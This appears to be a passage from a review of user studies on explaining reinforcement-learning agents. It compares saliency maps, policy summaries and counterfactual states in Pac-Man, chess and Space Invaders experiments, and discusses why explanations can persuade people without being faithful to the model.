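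Huber and colleagues compare their result with two other studies, reporting that people reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual states and 60% with reward decomposition. These scores don't reliably rank the methods because the tasks and scoring differed. In the reward-decomposition study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, participants had to rank types of reward by their importance to the agent, and the bars in the explanations showed values for those same types.

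### Choosing an agent for a job

Researchers often measure trust by asking people which agent they would let play for them. This tests whether people trust the better agent, which is more useful than testing whether an explanation makes them trust agents in general. Huber, Weitz and colleagues found that without saliency maps, people chose the better Pac-Man agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries than after watching random moments. Adding maps to the random moments seemed to help, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Adding them to the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries did not improve people's choices.

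Summaries of important moments can also hide the difference between two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states that matter most to each of them, even if one is much better overall. If their summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what one agent would have done in the other's place. The paper proposes summarising the states where the agents choose different actions.

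In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, participants chose between agents for two goals, scoring points and surviving. Neither kind of counterfactual state improved their choices, although people who saw the newer kind understood the strategies better. In Pac-Man, an agent that takes risks to catch blue ghosts can earn more points in less time, but Huber and colleagues explain that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also score more. So someone can understand what an agent is trying to do and still choose badly if they don't know which strategy works.

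### Solving chess puzzles with a map

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people perform a task themselves. Forty chess players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles, either without a map or with one that one of three methods had generated for the chess program Stockfish.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
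| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Puri and colleagues write that the object saliency maps were marginally better than no map, but in their table, players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without any, and took longer. In the introduction, they claim that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% over existing methods, but neither figure matches any comparison in the table. SARFA ranks above no map throughout the paper, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

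The players also weren't judging Stockfish. A map of the pieces behind the right move gives them a hint they can use without learning how the program found the move. An arrow pointing to the winning move would help them even more, but it wouldn't explain anything about the program.

### Why a map can persuade without being accurate

If the table is right, players using Greydanus and colleagues' maps answered about 7 seconds faster than players without maps but solved fewer puzzles. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. Some players may have answered faster because they took the highlighted pieces as a reason to stop looking, though the study didn't record how confident they were.

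Viewers usually can't check a saliency map against the network, so they can only compare it with their own idea of the game. Even a method that mostly outlines objects, as guided backpropagation did on image classifiers with scrambled weights, will highlight many things that seem relevant. The viewer then has to supply a reason why each one matters. Atrey and colleagues found that such explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective, so looking at more maps may never expose a mistake.

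People's ratings of explanations don't reliably match how much the explanations help them. In the Space Invaders study, Olson and colleagues report that all 60 participants found their explanations useful, including the 30 whose accuracy fell from 63% to 47%. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, by contrast, people who saw counterfactual states from the older method scored higher on understanding than people who saw none, but were less satisfied, with an average rating of 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. The newer method didn't raise satisfaction either, and some participants complained about flaws in the pictures.

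People can do well on a task even when the explanations they see are inaccurate. When Huber and colleagues ran the agents on the generated states, the agents didn't take the intended action for many of them. If the pictures in their user study were typical, roughly half of those from the newer method had a caption naming an action the agent wouldn't have taken. People could still learn from them, because seeing ghosts change repeatedly suggests that ghosts matter even when a particular picture is wrong. For the same reason, the older method's pictures could reveal that an agent couldn't see its ship, even if they didn't correctly show what would change its next move.

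A user study could test whether saliency maps persuade people even when they don't explain the network, by giving one group maps from an untrained network and telling them that the maps explain the trained one. If that group were as confident as people given genuine maps, their confidence would not be evidence that the maps are faithful to the trained network.

Computed measures can't replace user studies. In their 2026 work on bike sharing, Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier user studies as evidence that counterfactual explanations can improve understanding, but they use computed measures to compare four methods, including GANterfactual-RL. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, the method with the better computed scores helped people understand the agents better but didn't help them choose the right agent.
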